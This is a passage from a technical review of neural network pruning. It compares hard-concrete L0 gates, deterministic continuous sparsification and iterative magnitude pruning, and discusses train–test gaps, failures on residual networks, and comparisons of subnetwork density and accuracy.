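The method also doesn't require choosing how much to prune each layer. With one λ for the whole network, gradient descent determines how many connections each layer keeps. *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (Gale, Elsen and Hooker, 2019) reports this in a Transformer that translates English into German. At a density of 10%, the L0 penalty kept more of the word embeddings and feed-forward layers, and less of the parts that compute the queries and values for attention. But magnitude pruning with the same density in every layer did about as well, and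 better at the lowest densities. IMP can also give layers different densities if it ranks weights globally.

Shared gates let the method remove whole neurons, as Louizos and colleagues did in all their experiments. For a fully connected layer, they gave one gate to all the outgoing weights of a neuron, and charged

λ × (number of weights in the group) × P(open).

Keeping a neuron with many connections therefore adds more to the penalty than keeping one with few. A closed gate also removes a whole node from the diagram, which makes the network easier to read. But the fraction of open gates no longer equals the density. *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization* (Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues, 2022), which replaces λ with a limit on the expected fraction of open gates, gives an example with convolutional channels. If 80% of the channels in one layer stay open and 70% in the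 next, the second layer keeps only 56% of its weights (0.8 × 0.7).

Finally, the pruning happens within a single training run, and a computer could in principle skip the closed neurons while training continues. Gating individual weights offers less opportunity to skip computation. Gale and colleagues used one gate per weight in their translation experiments, and training with magnitude pruning was 1.24 times as fast as with the L0 penalty.

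### The results of 2017

Louizos and colleagues first tested the method on MNIST with Lenet-300-100, the network from Frankle and Carbin's main test. With a single λ, they kept 219 of the 784 input pixels, 214 of the 300 neurons in the first hidden layer and all 100 in the second, and the test error was 1.4%. This left about 69,000 weights, a density of 26%.

The group sizes explain the uneven pruning. A pixel has 300 outgoing weights, a neuron in the first hidden layer has 100, and one in the second has ten, so the penalties for keeping them are 300λ, 100λ and 10λ. The same thing happened in a small convolutional network, where Louizos and colleagues kept only 45 of the 800 inputs to a layer with 500 outgoing weights per input, but 462 of the 500 inputs to the last layer, which had ten per input.

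Setting λ separately for each layer reduced the first network to 266, 88 and 33 units, or about 27,000 weights, with an error of 1.8%. Two Bayesian methods had reached the same error with 28,000 to 29,000 weights. The hard-concrete gates were therefore about as good as the best alternatives in the comparison, and all these networks were far too large to read.

"Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization" tested the gates on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 using a Wide ResNet, an image-recognition network with 36.5 million weights, with gates on one layer in each block. The median error over five runs was 3.83% on CIFAR-10 and 18.75% on CIFAR-100. The same network with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, had errors of 3.89% and 18.85%. The differences are small and the dropout figures come from an earlier paper, so the results show that the gates did not harm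 accuracy, but not that they improved it.

These experiments also provide little evidence about the size of the final network. For the Wide ResNet, Louizos and colleagues reported the expected number of operations during training, based on the probability that each gate was open. Gale and colleagues later found errors in those operation counts. They trained the same kind of network on CIFAR-10 with one gate per weight, and reproduced the accuracy (95.34%, against 95.45% without gates) with a similar reduction in operations during training. But none of the gated weights was zero at test time.

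### The gap between training and testing

This result illustrates the main objection to random gates. The penalty lowers the expected number of open gates in a random network, but the user needs a small fixed network, and the two sizes can differ greatly. If 1,000 gates all have log α = −2 at the end of training, about 401 of them are open in any one random sample of the gates, an expected density of 40%. At test time, the 2017 rule keeps all 1,000, each at a value of 0.04, and the median rule keeps none.

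Savarese, Silva and Maire (2019), in *Winning the Lottery with Continuous Sparsification*, raise this objection and add that the output for a given input can change sharply from one training pass to the next. They proposed deterministic gates as a rival method, so they had an interest in showing the weaknesses of random ones, but the table supports their claim about the gap.

The gap matters less if training drives log α far from zero. At log α = 5 the gate is exactly 1 in 97% of samples, and at −5 it is exactly 0 in 97%, so the fixed network closely resembles the sampled ones. The noise itself pushes log α up for important weights, because a higher log α can lower the loss. In a linear network such as the two-weight example, a fluctuating gate makes the output fluctuate, and no choice of v can cancel that. With log α = −1, even the best v leaves about 59% of the error that deleting the weight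 would cause. With log α = 2, it leaves about 9%.

Gallego-Posada and colleagues observed this separation on MNIST, where the gates' medians started at about 0.8 and gathered near 0 and 1 by epoch 50. In a Wide ResNet, the medians stayed fractional until the researchers raised the gates' learning rate as part of their fix for the method's failure on residual networks. The penalty alone therefore does not guarantee separation, which depends on how the gates are trained.

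One reply to the objection is to change the test rule. Gallego-Posada and colleagues replace each random gate with its median:

median gate = min(1, max(0, σ(log α / β)(ζ − γ) + γ)).

The median rule differs from the 2017 rule only in dividing log α by β. It closes a gate when log α is below about −1.6, the point where the gate is closed in half of the samples. This threshold is easier to justify than the 2017 rule's −2.4, but the authors saw no significant difference between the two rules in preliminary experiments.

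The reruns by Savarese and colleagues suggest that the median rule is not enough. They trained two image-recognition networks on CIFAR-10 with one hard-concrete gate per weight, and fixed the gates by setting u to its expected value of 0.5 in the sampling formula. This gives the median gate, although they attribute the rule to Louizos and colleagues. The results were poor, and at densities below 10% the accuracy could be no better than guessing. Gale and colleagues also tried a modified test rule on a large residual network, without success. The choice of rule seems to matter less than whether the gates have separated by the end of training, because every reasonable rule gives nearly the same mask once they have.

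Savarese and colleagues then tried a different repair, in which they sampled several masks at epoch 160 of 200, kept the best one, and fine-tuned the weights for the remaining 40 epochs. Accuracy at low densities improved drastically, which suggests that the gap had caused much of the damage. The method still did poorly against the other pruning methods in their comparison, so the gap was probably not its only problem.

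Committing to one sampled mask has a drawback for anyone who wants to read the network. In the example with 1,000 gates at log α = −2, each sampled mask would keep about 401 connections, which matches the density during training, but two masks would share only about 160 of them. This may not matter to an engineer who only needs the network to work, but a reader would be explaining a circuit that was determined in large part by one random draw. Choosing the best of several draws would only partly correct this.

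The network can also adapt to the final mask. *BFHD* (2026), a method for combining clinical assessments, rounds the gates to 0 or 1 after training, freezes them, and fine-tunes the rest of the network. However, fine-tuning cannot reopen a gate that the rounding closed by mistake.

*BFHD* also makes the random gates closer to binary from the start, using β = 1/8 and a stretched range from −1 to 2. A gate with log α = 0 is then exactly 0 or 1 in 96% of samples, compared with 34% at the 2017 settings. The sampled networks look much more like the final one, but the loss provides a slope in only 4% of samples, and that slope can be as steep as 6, up from a maximum of 0.45. Narrowing the gap therefore makes the gradient rarer and more erratic, which is the problem the concrete distribution was meant to solve.

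Fractional gates are easier to handle when the weights train along with the gates. Gallego-Posada and colleagues multiply each fractional gate into its weights, which leaves the output unchanged and makes every gate 0 or 1. This does not work when the weights are frozen, because the rescaled weights are no longer those of the original network. It does not help in the search for matching subnetworks either. Savarese and colleagues point out that a fractional mask carries learned information about the sizes of the weights as well as which ones to keep, so testing the mask alone requires gates of exactly 0 or 1.

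## The case for deterministic gates that harden during training

Savarese and colleagues address the gap between training and testing by removing the randomness from the gates. In continuous sparsification (CS), each gate is a deterministic function of one trainable parameter, so the same parameters and input always produce the same output. The gate starts soft, which gives gradient descent a usable gradient, and hardens during training until it is almost exactly 0 or 1.

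### The objective and the schedule

Each weight w receives a parameter s, and its mask entry is a step function of s: 1 if s is positive and 0 otherwise. Minimising the loss plus λ times the number of positive s is the exact problem in a different notation. The step still has no usable slope, so CS replaces it with the sigmoid σ(κs), where κ is the sharpness, and trains the weights and gates together to minimise

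loss with weights σ(κs)·w + λ × (sum of all σ(κs)).

At κ = 1 the sigmoid is a gentle curve, and as κ grows it approaches the step. Savarese and colleagues multiply κ by the same factor after every training step, so that after t of T steps

κ = κ_T^(t/T),

where κ_T is the final sharpness, usually 200. When training ends they cut at s = 0, keeping the weights with positive s and deleting the rest. The final mask therefore contains no fractions.

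The table follows a gate whose parameter stays at s = −0.05.

| κ | Training completed | Gate σ(κs) | Slope with respect to s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 30% | 0.44 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 57% | 0.27 | 3.9 |
| 50 | 74% | 0.08 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.007 | 0.66 |
| 200 | 100% | 0.00005 | 0.009 |

The slope is κσ(κs)(1 − σ(κs)). It multiplies the gradients from both the loss and the penalty, so it determines how fast s can move in either direction. For this gate it peaks at about 4.5, when κ is 31 and training is 65% complete. By the end it is about 500 times smaller. If the loss is going to save the weight by raising s above zero, it has to do so around the middle of training, because the gate barely changes after that.

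Gates far from zero freeze first, so the last weights to be kept or removed are those whose gates training has left close to the threshold. A gate's slope peaks when κ is about 1.54/|s|, which is 31% of the way through training for a gate with s = −0.3 and 95% of the way for one with s = −0.01.

### Repeating the procedure in rounds

A single round is enough for ordinary pruning. To search for matching subnetworks, Savarese and colleagues run several rounds, usually five. At the start of each new round κ returns to 1, and every gate parameter changes to

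s ← min(κ_T·s, s0),

where s0 is the value at which all the gates began. Suppose s0 is 0 and κ_T is 200. A gate that ended the round at −0.05 restarts at −10, where its value is 0.00005 and its slope is equally small, so it stays closed. A gate that ended at 0.05 restarts at 0, with a value of 0.5, and the next round decides again whether to keep its weight. The rule preserves the deletions and puts the survivors through another selection.

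Each round starts from the weights the previous round ended with, as in the "continue" variant of magnitude pruning. Savarese and colleagues rewind the surviving weights only once, after the last round, to their values from epoch 2, then retrain them to see whether the subnetwork is matching. Unlike IMP, CS doesn't remove a fixed fraction of the weights each round. On ResNet-20, a small image-recognition network, it did most of its pruning in the first few rounds, and the density stayed roughly constant after that.

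### Whether removing the noise helps

Without sampling, the gradient contains no noise from the mask, although it still varies with the batch of training examples. The difference between the trained and tested networks also becomes small if few gates finish near the threshold. At κ = 200, a gate is within 0.01 of 0 or 1 if s is more than 0.023 away from zero. At κ = 500, this distance is 0.009. In his doctoral thesis, *Principled Approximation Methods for Efficient and Scalable Deep Learning*, Savarese (2025) reports that fine-tuning after the cut is typically unnecessary when the final sharpness is about 500 or more.

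Savarese and colleagues compared CS with hard-concrete gates on ResNet-20, looking for the smallest subnetwork whose accuracy was within two percentage points of the full network's. Hard-concrete gates had to keep 86.4% of the weights, while CS kept 5.6%. The gap is very large, but hard-concrete gates had other known problems with residual networks, including a learning rate too low for the gates to separate.

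They also built a version of their procedure with random gates, called Iterative Stochastic Sparsification (ISS). At each training step, ISS samples every mask entry as 0 or 1, with probability σ(s) of a 1, and estimates the gradient with the straight-through estimator. After each round, it permanently deletes every weight whose s has fallen below its starting value. Without this deletion rule, ISS removed weights quickly only when λ was so large that accuracy suffered.

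In their first test, Savarese and colleagues froze a six-layer convolutional network at its random initial weights and learned only a mask for CIFAR-10, which produces what Zhou and colleagues call a "supermask". When about 50% of the weights were kept, the random and deterministic gates reached similar peak accuracy, but the deterministic gates took fewer epochs. The deterministic method, CS, also found masks that kept 25% of the weights or fewer and reached 75% test accuracy, while the random method found no competitive mask that kept less than 50%.

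In the second test, Savarese and colleagues trained the same architecture in rounds, 30 for ISS and four for CS, and retrained the resulting subnetworks from their initial weights. To make the comparison fairer, they rewound the weights between rounds in CS as well. The CS subnetworks were considerably smaller and more accurate, and the researchers conclude that deterministic gates are fundamental to finding winning tickets.

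That conclusion is too strong for this evidence, because the two procedures differ in more than the noise. ISS has no schedule for hardening its probabilities, and its gradient estimator is biased. Its gate parameters needed a learning rate of 20 or 100, while those in CS used 0.0003 and a different optimiser. In the second test, CS also ran from 16 different starting values and ISS from only one. Hard-concrete gates do not use the straight-through estimator that ISS uses to pass gradients through a sampled 0 or 1, so a failure of ISS is weak evidence against them.

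Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models*, come closer to isolating the effect of the noise. They learn gates for whole components of a language model, such as attention heads, while its weights stay frozen. They start from hard-concrete gates and remove only the random number from the formula. With 80% of the components kept, mean accuracy on a set of benchmarks rose from 59.95% to 61.74% for LLaMA-7B, but only from 61.58% to 61.65% for DeepSeekMoE-16B. The comparison still doesn't fully isolate the noise, because they also added a penalty on gates between 0 and 1. For LLaMA-7B, a separate modification that let gates exceed 1 gained a further 2.2 points, more than the switch to deterministic gates. Removing the noise therefore seems to help, but by an amount that varies between models, and even the sparsest networks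 in these experiments keep far too many components to be readable.

### Hardening with and without noise

A deterministic gate that stays soft throughout training also leaves a gap between the trained model and its hardened version. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) reports such a gap in a related setting, decision trees whose branches are sigmoids. With the temperature fixed at 100, which makes the sigmoid very soft, accuracy was 46.9% for the soft tree and 27.05% after its branches were hardened. Trees with sharp branches from the start did not learn well either, and a gradual schedule was necessary.

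*Your Transformer Is Secretly Elastic* (2026) tests the same trade-off on a pruned image model, using eight fixed temperatures between 0.01 and 5. Mean accuracy was highest at 0.1, equivalent to a sharpness of 10. The paper's explanation is that the sigmoid must be sharp enough to resemble real pruning but smooth enough to pass a gradient to units near the threshold. CS moves through the whole range, so it doesn't require choosing one value.

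Random gates can also harden during training. *Sparse by Rule* (2025), which prunes networks of spiking neurons, reached 83.9% accuracy when the temperature of its random masks fell from 1 to 0.1, and 82.4% when the temperature stayed at 1. The masks were still random at the end, so the method had to freeze one sampled mask and then fine-tune the weights. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) also lowers the temperature of its random gates during training, then keeps the weights whose gate parameter is positive, as CS does.

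Noise may also help early in training. A deterministic gate has one value at a time, so gradient descent uses only the slope at the current mask, whereas sampling tries many masks. *Reservoir of Importance* (2026) gives the randomness its own temperature, which starts high to encourage broad exploration and falls during training. If two groups of connections could do the same job, this might help the search leave the worse one. None of the tests of CS against random gates gave the random gates such a schedule, so they don't show whether CS's advantage comes from the absence of noise or from the hardening.

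### What the soft objective can get wrong

Randomness has another benefit, which CS loses. With random gates and fixed weights, an intermediate probability never beats both ends. A deterministic gate g multiplies the weight directly, and the loss can then favour a fraction. For the first weight of the two-weight example, at λ = 1, the error and penalty add up to

4(1 − g)² + g,

which is lowest at g = 0.875. Raising κ does not necessarily change this. Gradient descent can hold the gate at 0.875 by lowering s from 1.95 at κ = 1 to 0.0097 at κ = 200. The cut at zero still keeps the right weight here, but the gate has not hardened, and the cut changes the network.

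With the very small λ that Savarese and colleagues use, the preferred fraction is so close to 1 that this hardly matters. Methods with a stronger count penalty often add a term that discourages fractions. Huang and colleagues penalise the average of r(1 − r), where r is a score between 0 and 1 for how firmly a component is retained. *SPAR* (2026), which prunes models that control robots from images and instructions, also penalises intermediate gate values. Its sharpness κ rises only from 1 to 10, and at κ = 10 a gate with s = 0.05 would still have a value of 0.62.

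Training the weights along with the gates creates another loophole. In the two-weight example, both gates could fall to 0.001 while the weights grew to 200 and 1,000. The products would still be 0.2 and 1.0, so the error would be zero and the total at λ = 1 would be just the penalty of 0.002, compared with 1.25 for the best real mask. Weight decay discourages such large weights, and training usually ends long before they could develop, but the example shows that the soft objective can be low even when the subnetwork isn't small.

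Savarese acknowledges the general problem in his thesis. CS minimises the soft objective for each κ and lets κ grow, whereas the exact problem requires letting κ grow first and then minimising. Swapping the order gives a lower bound on the true minimum, and the bound may not be close. He also identifies a second source of error, which is that a sharper objective takes more steps to minimise, but CS adds none so that it stays fast. He lists other S-shaped functions that could replace the sigmoid but has not tested them.

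### Where the sparsity comes from

Savarese and colleagues varied λ, the weight on CS's L0 penalty, between 0 and 10^-8 on ResNet-20, with three combinations of starting value (s0) and final sharpness (κ_T). Accuracy and density barely changed, even though CS is usually presented as an approximation to L0 regularisation. The largest λ gave a slightly smaller subnetwork only with s0 = 0.05 and κ_T = 200. Setting λ to zero removes the L0 term, so something else did most of the pruning in these runs.

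A rough calculation shows why. If the gates use the same learning rate and momentum as the weights, a penalty of λ = 10^-8 can lower s by less than 0.001 over a full round of 85 epochs, even if the gate's slope is always as large as κ allows. A gate that starts at 0.05 would have to fall more than fifty times as far to close. The penalty could still decide whether a gate closes when the loss leaves it very near zero, but the study of λ did not include s0 = 0, where this would matter most. One round of CS starting from s0 = 0 removed about 94% of the weights in VGG-16, another image-recognition network.

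The starting value and the hardening explain part of the result. If s0 is −0.2, a gate that never moves has a value of 0.45 at κ = 1 and about 0.000000002 at κ = 100, so its weight disappears even without a penalty term. A weight is kept only if it reduces the loss enough for gradient descent to raise its s by 0.2 before the gate freezes. The negative starting value therefore sets a threshold for keeping a weight, as λ does in the exact problem, but the threshold is how far s must move during training instead of how much the weight must reduce the loss. This doesn't explain why gates that start above zero close. The loss itself has to push their s down, as happens when a smaller weight would fit the data better.

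A reviewer for NeurIPS, which accepted the paper, suggested separating the effect of the regularisation from that of distributing the weights differently across layers (NeurIPS, 2020). A method could do well because it chooses good individual weights, or merely because it gives each layer a suitable number of them.

### The effect of multiplying a gate by a weight

Jacobs and Burkholz (2024), in *Mask in the Mirror*, propose that the multiplication itself favours sparse networks. They analyse a simpler gate m, which can take any value, and train it together with the weight w under weight decay on both:

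loss with weights m·w + α × (sum of all m² + w²).

For a given product x = m·w, the sum m² + w² is smallest when m and w have equal absolute values, and it then equals 2|x|. Minimising the loss with a penalty of α(m² + w²) is therefore equivalent to minimising it with an L1 penalty of strength 2α on x. But spred, an earlier method based on this equivalence, prunes better than a direct L1 penalty. Since the two have the same minimum, Jacobs and Burkholz look for the explanation in the path that training takes.

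A gradient step on m and w changes their product m² + w² times as fast as it would change an ordinary weight. Jacobs and Burkholz write this rate, up to constant factors, as

√(x² + a²),

where a depends initially on the difference between m² and w², and weight decay shrinks it exponentially. When a is 1, a product of 1 moves at a rate of 1.41 and a product of 0.01 at a rate of 1.00, so large and small weights learn at similar speeds. When a has fallen to 0.001, the rates are 1.00 and 0.01. The large weight now adapts a hundred times as fast and does most of the remaining fitting, while the small one has little chance to grow.

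This changes which solution training reaches when several fit the data equally well. Suppose a linear network has to satisfy 2·x1 + x2 = 2. The solution with the smallest sum of squares, x1 = 0.8 and x2 = 0.4, uses both weights. The solution with the smallest sum of absolute values, x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, uses only one. Jacobs and Burkholz show that as a shrinks, training moves from favoring a small sum of squares (L2) towards favoring a small sum of absolute values (L1). For linear regression with more weights than data points, they prove that training converges to the favored solution among those that fit the data exactly, provided that weight decay fades out in time. The network can therefore learn with all its weights first and become sparse later.

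PILoT starts with unequal m and w and varies the weight decay during training. It was tested on a linear problem with 40 data points and 100 weights, of which only five were nonzero in the true solution. Averaged over five initialisations, PILoT recovered the true solution, while spred and the direct L1 penalty did not. Spred starts with m and w equal in size, so their product slows to a halt as it approaches zero and cannot change sign.

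Jacobs and Burkholz's analysis does not apply directly to CS, though they say it gives insight into CS as well. CS uses no weight decay on s, and its gates cannot exceed 1, so the penalty for a weight x is smallest when the gate is fully open and w = x. This penalty is proportional to x², so it is an ordinary L2 penalty and does not favor zeros.

Part of the argument about speed does carry over. If κ is held fixed for a moment and the gates and weights share a learning rate, the product in CS moves at a rate of

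σ(κs)² + w² × (slope of the gate)².

Only the second term grows with the size of the weight. For the gate at s = −0.05, this term is negligible at κ = 1. At κ = 20, it supplies 68% of the rate for a weight of 0.1 but 2% for a weight of 0.01, so larger weights gain an advantage just as the gates are settling open or closed. The advantage disappears once the gates freeze. This makes it plausible that CS has an implicit bias toward sparse solutions, but it is a much weaker result than the theorem for free gates.

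Follow-up work has mostly broadened the theory. *Mirror, Mirror of the Flow* (2025), by Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz, extends it to other forms of regularisation that change during training. *Hyperbolic Aware Minimization* (2025) builds a bias towards sparsity into the optimiser, and *Linear regression with overparameterized linear neural networks* (2025) bounds how closely training on products approximates a bias towards a low L1 norm in linear networks. The original analysis requires a separate gate for every weight. Jacobs and Burkholz show that it fails when all the weights of a neuron share a gate, so it cannot explain sparsity in masks over whole neurons.

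## Which method finds the smaller subnetwork at equal accuracy

To compare subnetwork sizes directly, one would fix an accuracy and count the weights each method needs to reach it. Pruning experiments usually fix several densities instead and measure the accuracy at each, which gives a curve for every method. If two curves cross, the better method depends on the accuracy required. The curves also shift with training length and with how a method distributes weights across layers, so a method can do better for reasons that have little to do with how it chooses individual weights.

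### Hard-concrete gates against gradual magnitude pruning

Gale and colleagues ran more than 4,000 experiments comparing magnitude pruning with hard-concrete gates and with variational dropout, which adds noise to each weight, trains the strength of that noise, and deletes the weights whose noise ends up largest relative to their size. They had invented none of these methods, so they had no obvious stake in the outcome. They gave every method the same number of training steps and put no limit on tuning. They also tested deleting weights at random, as a baseline that any useful method should beat.

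They used gradual magnitude pruning, not IMP. Within a single training run, they removed the smallest weights at regular intervals until the network reached its target density. Later gradient updates could revive a removed weight. The results therefore test whether a weight's size is a good guide to its importance, but not the effect of repeated rounds of training.

In tests of the translation Transformer at densities from 50% down to 2%, hard-concrete gates and variational dropout gave the best translations when the network kept a large or moderate share of its weights. Magnitude pruning gave the best translations at low densities, which matter most for finding the smallest subnetwork. Deleting weights at random also worked surprisingly well, which suggests that part of every method's success on this model came from the network's ability to recover from losing weights.

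For ResNet-50, by contrast, which has about 25 million weights, Gale and colleagues tried 320 settings of hard-concrete gates on ImageNet, combining four starting values for the gates, 20 values of λ for each, and four combinations of other regularisers. The network either kept its full accuracy and all its weights, or lost weights and did no better than guessing. Training looked normal until the L0 penalty began to fall, and then the accuracy collapsed. Doubling the length of training or changing β did not help. Variational dropout matched or beat magnitude pruning on this network, and kept more than 70% accuracy with less than 4% of the weights (the full network scored 76.7%).

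Gale and colleagues cautioned that some method might do much better under settings they had not tried, and this turned out to be true of hard-concrete gates on residual networks.

### Why the gates failed on residual networks

A residual network, such as ResNet-50, adds the input of each block of layers to the block's output. Gallego-Posada and colleagues saw the same failure in a Wide ResNet with one gate per channel and traced it to two settings they had taken from Louizos and colleagues.

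One problem was the learning rate of the gates, which was 0.1, the same as for the weights. Each gate started with log α at about 0.85, well above the −1.6 at which the median rule closes a gate. At that rate the gates hardly moved, and the final network kept 99.8% of its weights. When Gallego-Posada and colleagues limited the expected density to close more gates, the medians drifted towards zero together instead of separating. Gates that cross the closing threshold as a group remove useful channels along with useless ones, which would explain why Gale and colleagues saw either no pruning or a collapse. Raising the rate to 6 let the gates separate, and most medians ended near 0 or 1.

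The other setting was weight decay. Louizos and colleagues penalised the expected square of each gated weight,

P(open) × v²,

where v is the weight's value before gating. Training can lower this product by shrinking v, as intended, or by closing the gate. The slope with respect to P(open) is v², so weight decay pushes hardest on the gates of the largest weights. If the squared weights of one channel add up to 4 and those of another add up to 1, the first channel's gate receives four times the push towards zero. This is close to the opposite of magnitude pruning. In runs that should have closed 30% of the gates, about 60% closed. Gallego-Posada and colleagues fixed this by blocking the gradient of the weight decay from reaching the gates, so that it acts only on v.

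With both changes, residual networks could be sparse and still accurate. A Wide ResNet that kept 16% of its weights had an error of 4.28% on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.96% for one that kept 82%. The change in learning rate probably explains more of the earlier failure, because half of the settings that Gale and colleagues tried on ResNet-50 used no weight decay.

These repairs do not fully resolve the failure that Gale and colleagues found with one gate per weight. It recurred when Gallego-Posada and colleagues used one gate per weight in a ResNet-18. With low learning rates for the gates, training removed no weights. With higher rates, the density stayed constant for much of the training and then dropped suddenly, which damaged accuracy. They attribute this to the single noisy gradient that each weight's gate receives per batch of examples, whereas a channel's gate combines information from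 many weights. They solved the problem by training the gates with Adam, an optimiser that adapts each parameter's step size to its recent gradients.

The original experiments fit this explanation. Gale and colleagues used Adam for the Transformer, where the gates worked, and gradient descent with momentum for ResNet-50, where they failed. But the two models differ in many other ways, and Gallego-Posada and colleagues leave open whether switching to Adam alone would have made the gates work on ResNet-50.

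### What the repaired gates achieve

Gallego-Posada and colleagues then compared their gates with magnitude pruning on ResNet-50. Both methods removed whole filters (the sets of weights that each compute one channel), so the comparison didn't test how well they choose individual weights. The table gives the lowest error on ImageNet, where the full network's error was 23.9%.

| Target density (filters) | Gates, one limit for the whole network | Gates, one limit per layer | Magnitude pruning per layer, after 20 epochs of fine-tuning |
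|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 24.7% | 25.0% | 24.7% |
| 70% | 25.5% | 27.0% | 26.1% |
| 50% | 27.5% | 27.9% | 29.2% |
| 30% | 29.7% | 31.7% | 34.7% |

The fair comparison is between the two columns with a fixed density in every layer. Magnitude pruning did slightly better at 90% and 70% density, and the gates did better at 50% and 30%. Using the gates to learn each layer's density, instead of fixing it, lowered the error further at every overall density.

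Gallego-Posada and colleagues were proposing a version of the gates, and they compared it with a weak form of magnitude pruning. They took a trained network, deleted all the unwanted filters in one cut, and fine-tuned the rest at a small constant learning rate. Earlier work had found that several small cuts work better than a single large one, and that retraining at the original learning rates works better than fine-tuning. The fine-tuning was also unfinished, since the error at 30% density was still falling, from 36.9% after ten epochs to 34.7% after 20. These results show that the gates beat a single cut at low densities, but not that they beat IMP.

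In a test that removed individual weights from Lenet-300-100, a small digit-recognition network, the gates reached an error of 1.64% at 5% density, slightly better than the full network's 1.72%. Magnitude pruning, with one cut per layer and 200 epochs of retraining, only reached 3.69%. But Frankle and Carbin pruned the same architecture by magnitude in rounds and kept its full accuracy down to a density of 3.6%. The poor result at 5% is therefore due more to pruning in a single cut than to choosing weights by size.

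When the target was to keep 1% of the weights in a small convolutional network, the single cut left five weights in the first layer, and the error stayed at 89%, about the level of guessing. The gates reached an error of 1.26%, but they kept 1.55% of the weights instead of 1%.

The results for ResNet-18 on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, were closer. Magnitude pruning had lower error at densities of 20%, 10% and 5%. The gates had clearly lower error only at a target density of 1%, with 47% against 69%, but they kept 1.9% of the weights, nearly twice as many as magnitude pruning. Gale and colleagues had found the reverse on the Transformer, where gates did better at higher densities and magnitude pruning did better at lower ones. Differences in pruning procedure probably explain much of this disagreement. Gale and colleagues removed weights gradually on a carefully tuned schedule,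 which limits the damage at low densities, whereas Gallego-Posada and colleagues pruned once and then fine-tuned for 120 extra epochs.

### Continuous sparsification against IMP

Savarese and colleagues compared CS with IMP on CIFAR-10, using ResNet-20 and VGG-16. They trained for 85 epochs per round and repeated everything with three random seeds. IMP ran for 30 rounds, deleting the smallest 20% of the remaining weights across the whole network in each round. CS ran for five rounds from each of 11 starting values of the gates. The table shows the smallest subnetwork that equalled the full network's accuracy after rewinding to epoch 2 and retraining.

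| Method | ResNet-20 density | ResNet-20 accuracy | VGG-16 density | VGG-16 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 100% | 90.55% | 100% | 92.35% |
| IMP with rewinding | 20.9% | 90.57% | 1.8% | 92.36% |
| IMP without rewinding between rounds | 16.7% | 91.00% | 1.8% | 92.56% |
| CS | **12.3%** | 91.43% | **1.7%** | 93.35% |

On ResNet-20, CS needed 41% fewer weights than IMP with rewinding and 26% fewer than IMP without it. IMP without rewinding is the fairer comparison because, like CS, it keeps its trained weights between rounds. On VGG-16, the two methods found subnetworks of practically equal size. The difference was smaller than the effect of one more round of IMP, which would have lowered its density from 1.8% to 1.4%. CS was 0.8 to 1 percentage point more accurate, however.

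The 26% is less certain than it looks, because IMP with a fixed p can reach only certain densities. Without rewinding, IMP passed with 16.7% of the weights but failed after the next round, which left about 13.4%. The smallest density at which this version would pass is therefore between the two, and smaller cuts near the end would have located it. If it is just above 13.4%, the CS subnetwork is only about 8% smaller. But the CS subnetwork passed by almost 0.9 points, so a finer search over its starting values would probably have found a smaller one that still passed. CS did, however, have more chances, with 55 candidate masks to IMP's 30.

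Savarese and colleagues also made IMP delete the same fraction of weights in each round as CS had. CS still gave better subnetworks, and they conclude that it chooses better weights to remove. But CS does most of its pruning in the first few rounds, and IMP performs worse with large cuts. Its results worsened when they raised p from 20% to 40%. The matched runs therefore forced IMP onto a schedule that suits CS, and they matched only the total number of deletions, not the number in each layer.

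In the other test, Savarese and colleagues made CS follow IMP's schedule. This sequential version removes the 20% of weights with the lowest gate parameters after each round, for 30 rounds. Apart from training the gates, it differs from IMP mainly in ranking weights by gate parameter instead of absolute value. They say only that it might be competitive with IMP, and its subnetworks were considerably worse than those of ordinary CS. Much of the benefit of CS therefore seems to come from letting the method decide how many weights to remove and when, and less from the gates ranking weights better.

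The two methods also used different amounts of computation. Run one after another, the CS searches took 4,675 epochs (11 starting values × 5 rounds × 85 epochs), compared with 2,550 for IMP. Each CS epoch also took about 10% longer because of the extra gate parameters, so the whole search took about twice as long. With 11 machines working in parallel, CS would take only as long as 425 epochs, while IMP must run its rounds in order. If the only goal is the smallest matching subnetwork, IMP can stop early. On ResNet-20 without rewinding, it needed eight rounds, or 680 epochs, to reach 16.7%, plus a ninth to show that the next smaller subnetwork no longer matched.

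All of this evidence comes from the researchers who invented CS. Savarese's 2025 thesis presents the same comparison again, so it is not a replication.

### Pruning once instead of searching for a matching subnetwork

Savarese and colleagues also tested CS as an ordinary pruning method, fine-tuning the surviving weights instead of rewinding them. Their comparison on ResNet-20 included four methods besides CS and hard-concrete gates. The smallest networks within two percentage points of full accuracy had these densities:

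- CS: 5.6%
- gradual magnitude pruning: 14%
- network slimming, which puts an L1 penalty on trainable scaling factors: 15%
- an older form of magnitude pruning: 20%
- AMC, which uses reinforcement learning: 50%
- hard-concrete gates: 86.4%

Continuous Sparsification (CS) kept 60% fewer weights than the next-best method. Savarese and colleagues had to adapt three of the other methods (network slimming, AMC and hard-concrete gates) because they were designed to remove whole filters. The result for hard-concrete gates was also obtained before the repairs for residual networks.

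Limited compute restricted the ResNet-50 experiments on ImageNet to a single round of CS, with five starting values. The table gives accuracy at four approximate densities, with the actual density in brackets where it differs.

| Method | 10% | 5% | 2% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual magnitude pruning | 73.9% | 70.6% | 57.9% | 44.8% |
| IMP, retrained from early weights | 73.6% | 69.2% | – | – |
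| CS, fine-tuned | – | 72.4% (4.7%) | 70.0% | 66.8% (1.1%) |
| CS, retrained from early weights | 75.5% (8.2%) | 71.1% (4.7%) | 67.9% | 64.9% (1.1%) |

CS reaches 70% accuracy with 2% of the weights. Gradual magnitude pruning needs just under 5%, estimated by interpolating between its results at 5% and 2%. The gap is large, but Savarese and colleagues note that the methods used different learning rates and numbers of epochs, which complicates the comparison. There are no figures for IMP below 5% of the weights, where CS's advantage over gradual pruning is greatest.

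### Why the rankings change

On ImageNet, gradual magnitude pruning loses 26 points of accuracy as density falls from about 5% to about 1%, while CS loses fewer than six. Much of this difference could come from how each method divides the weights among the layers.

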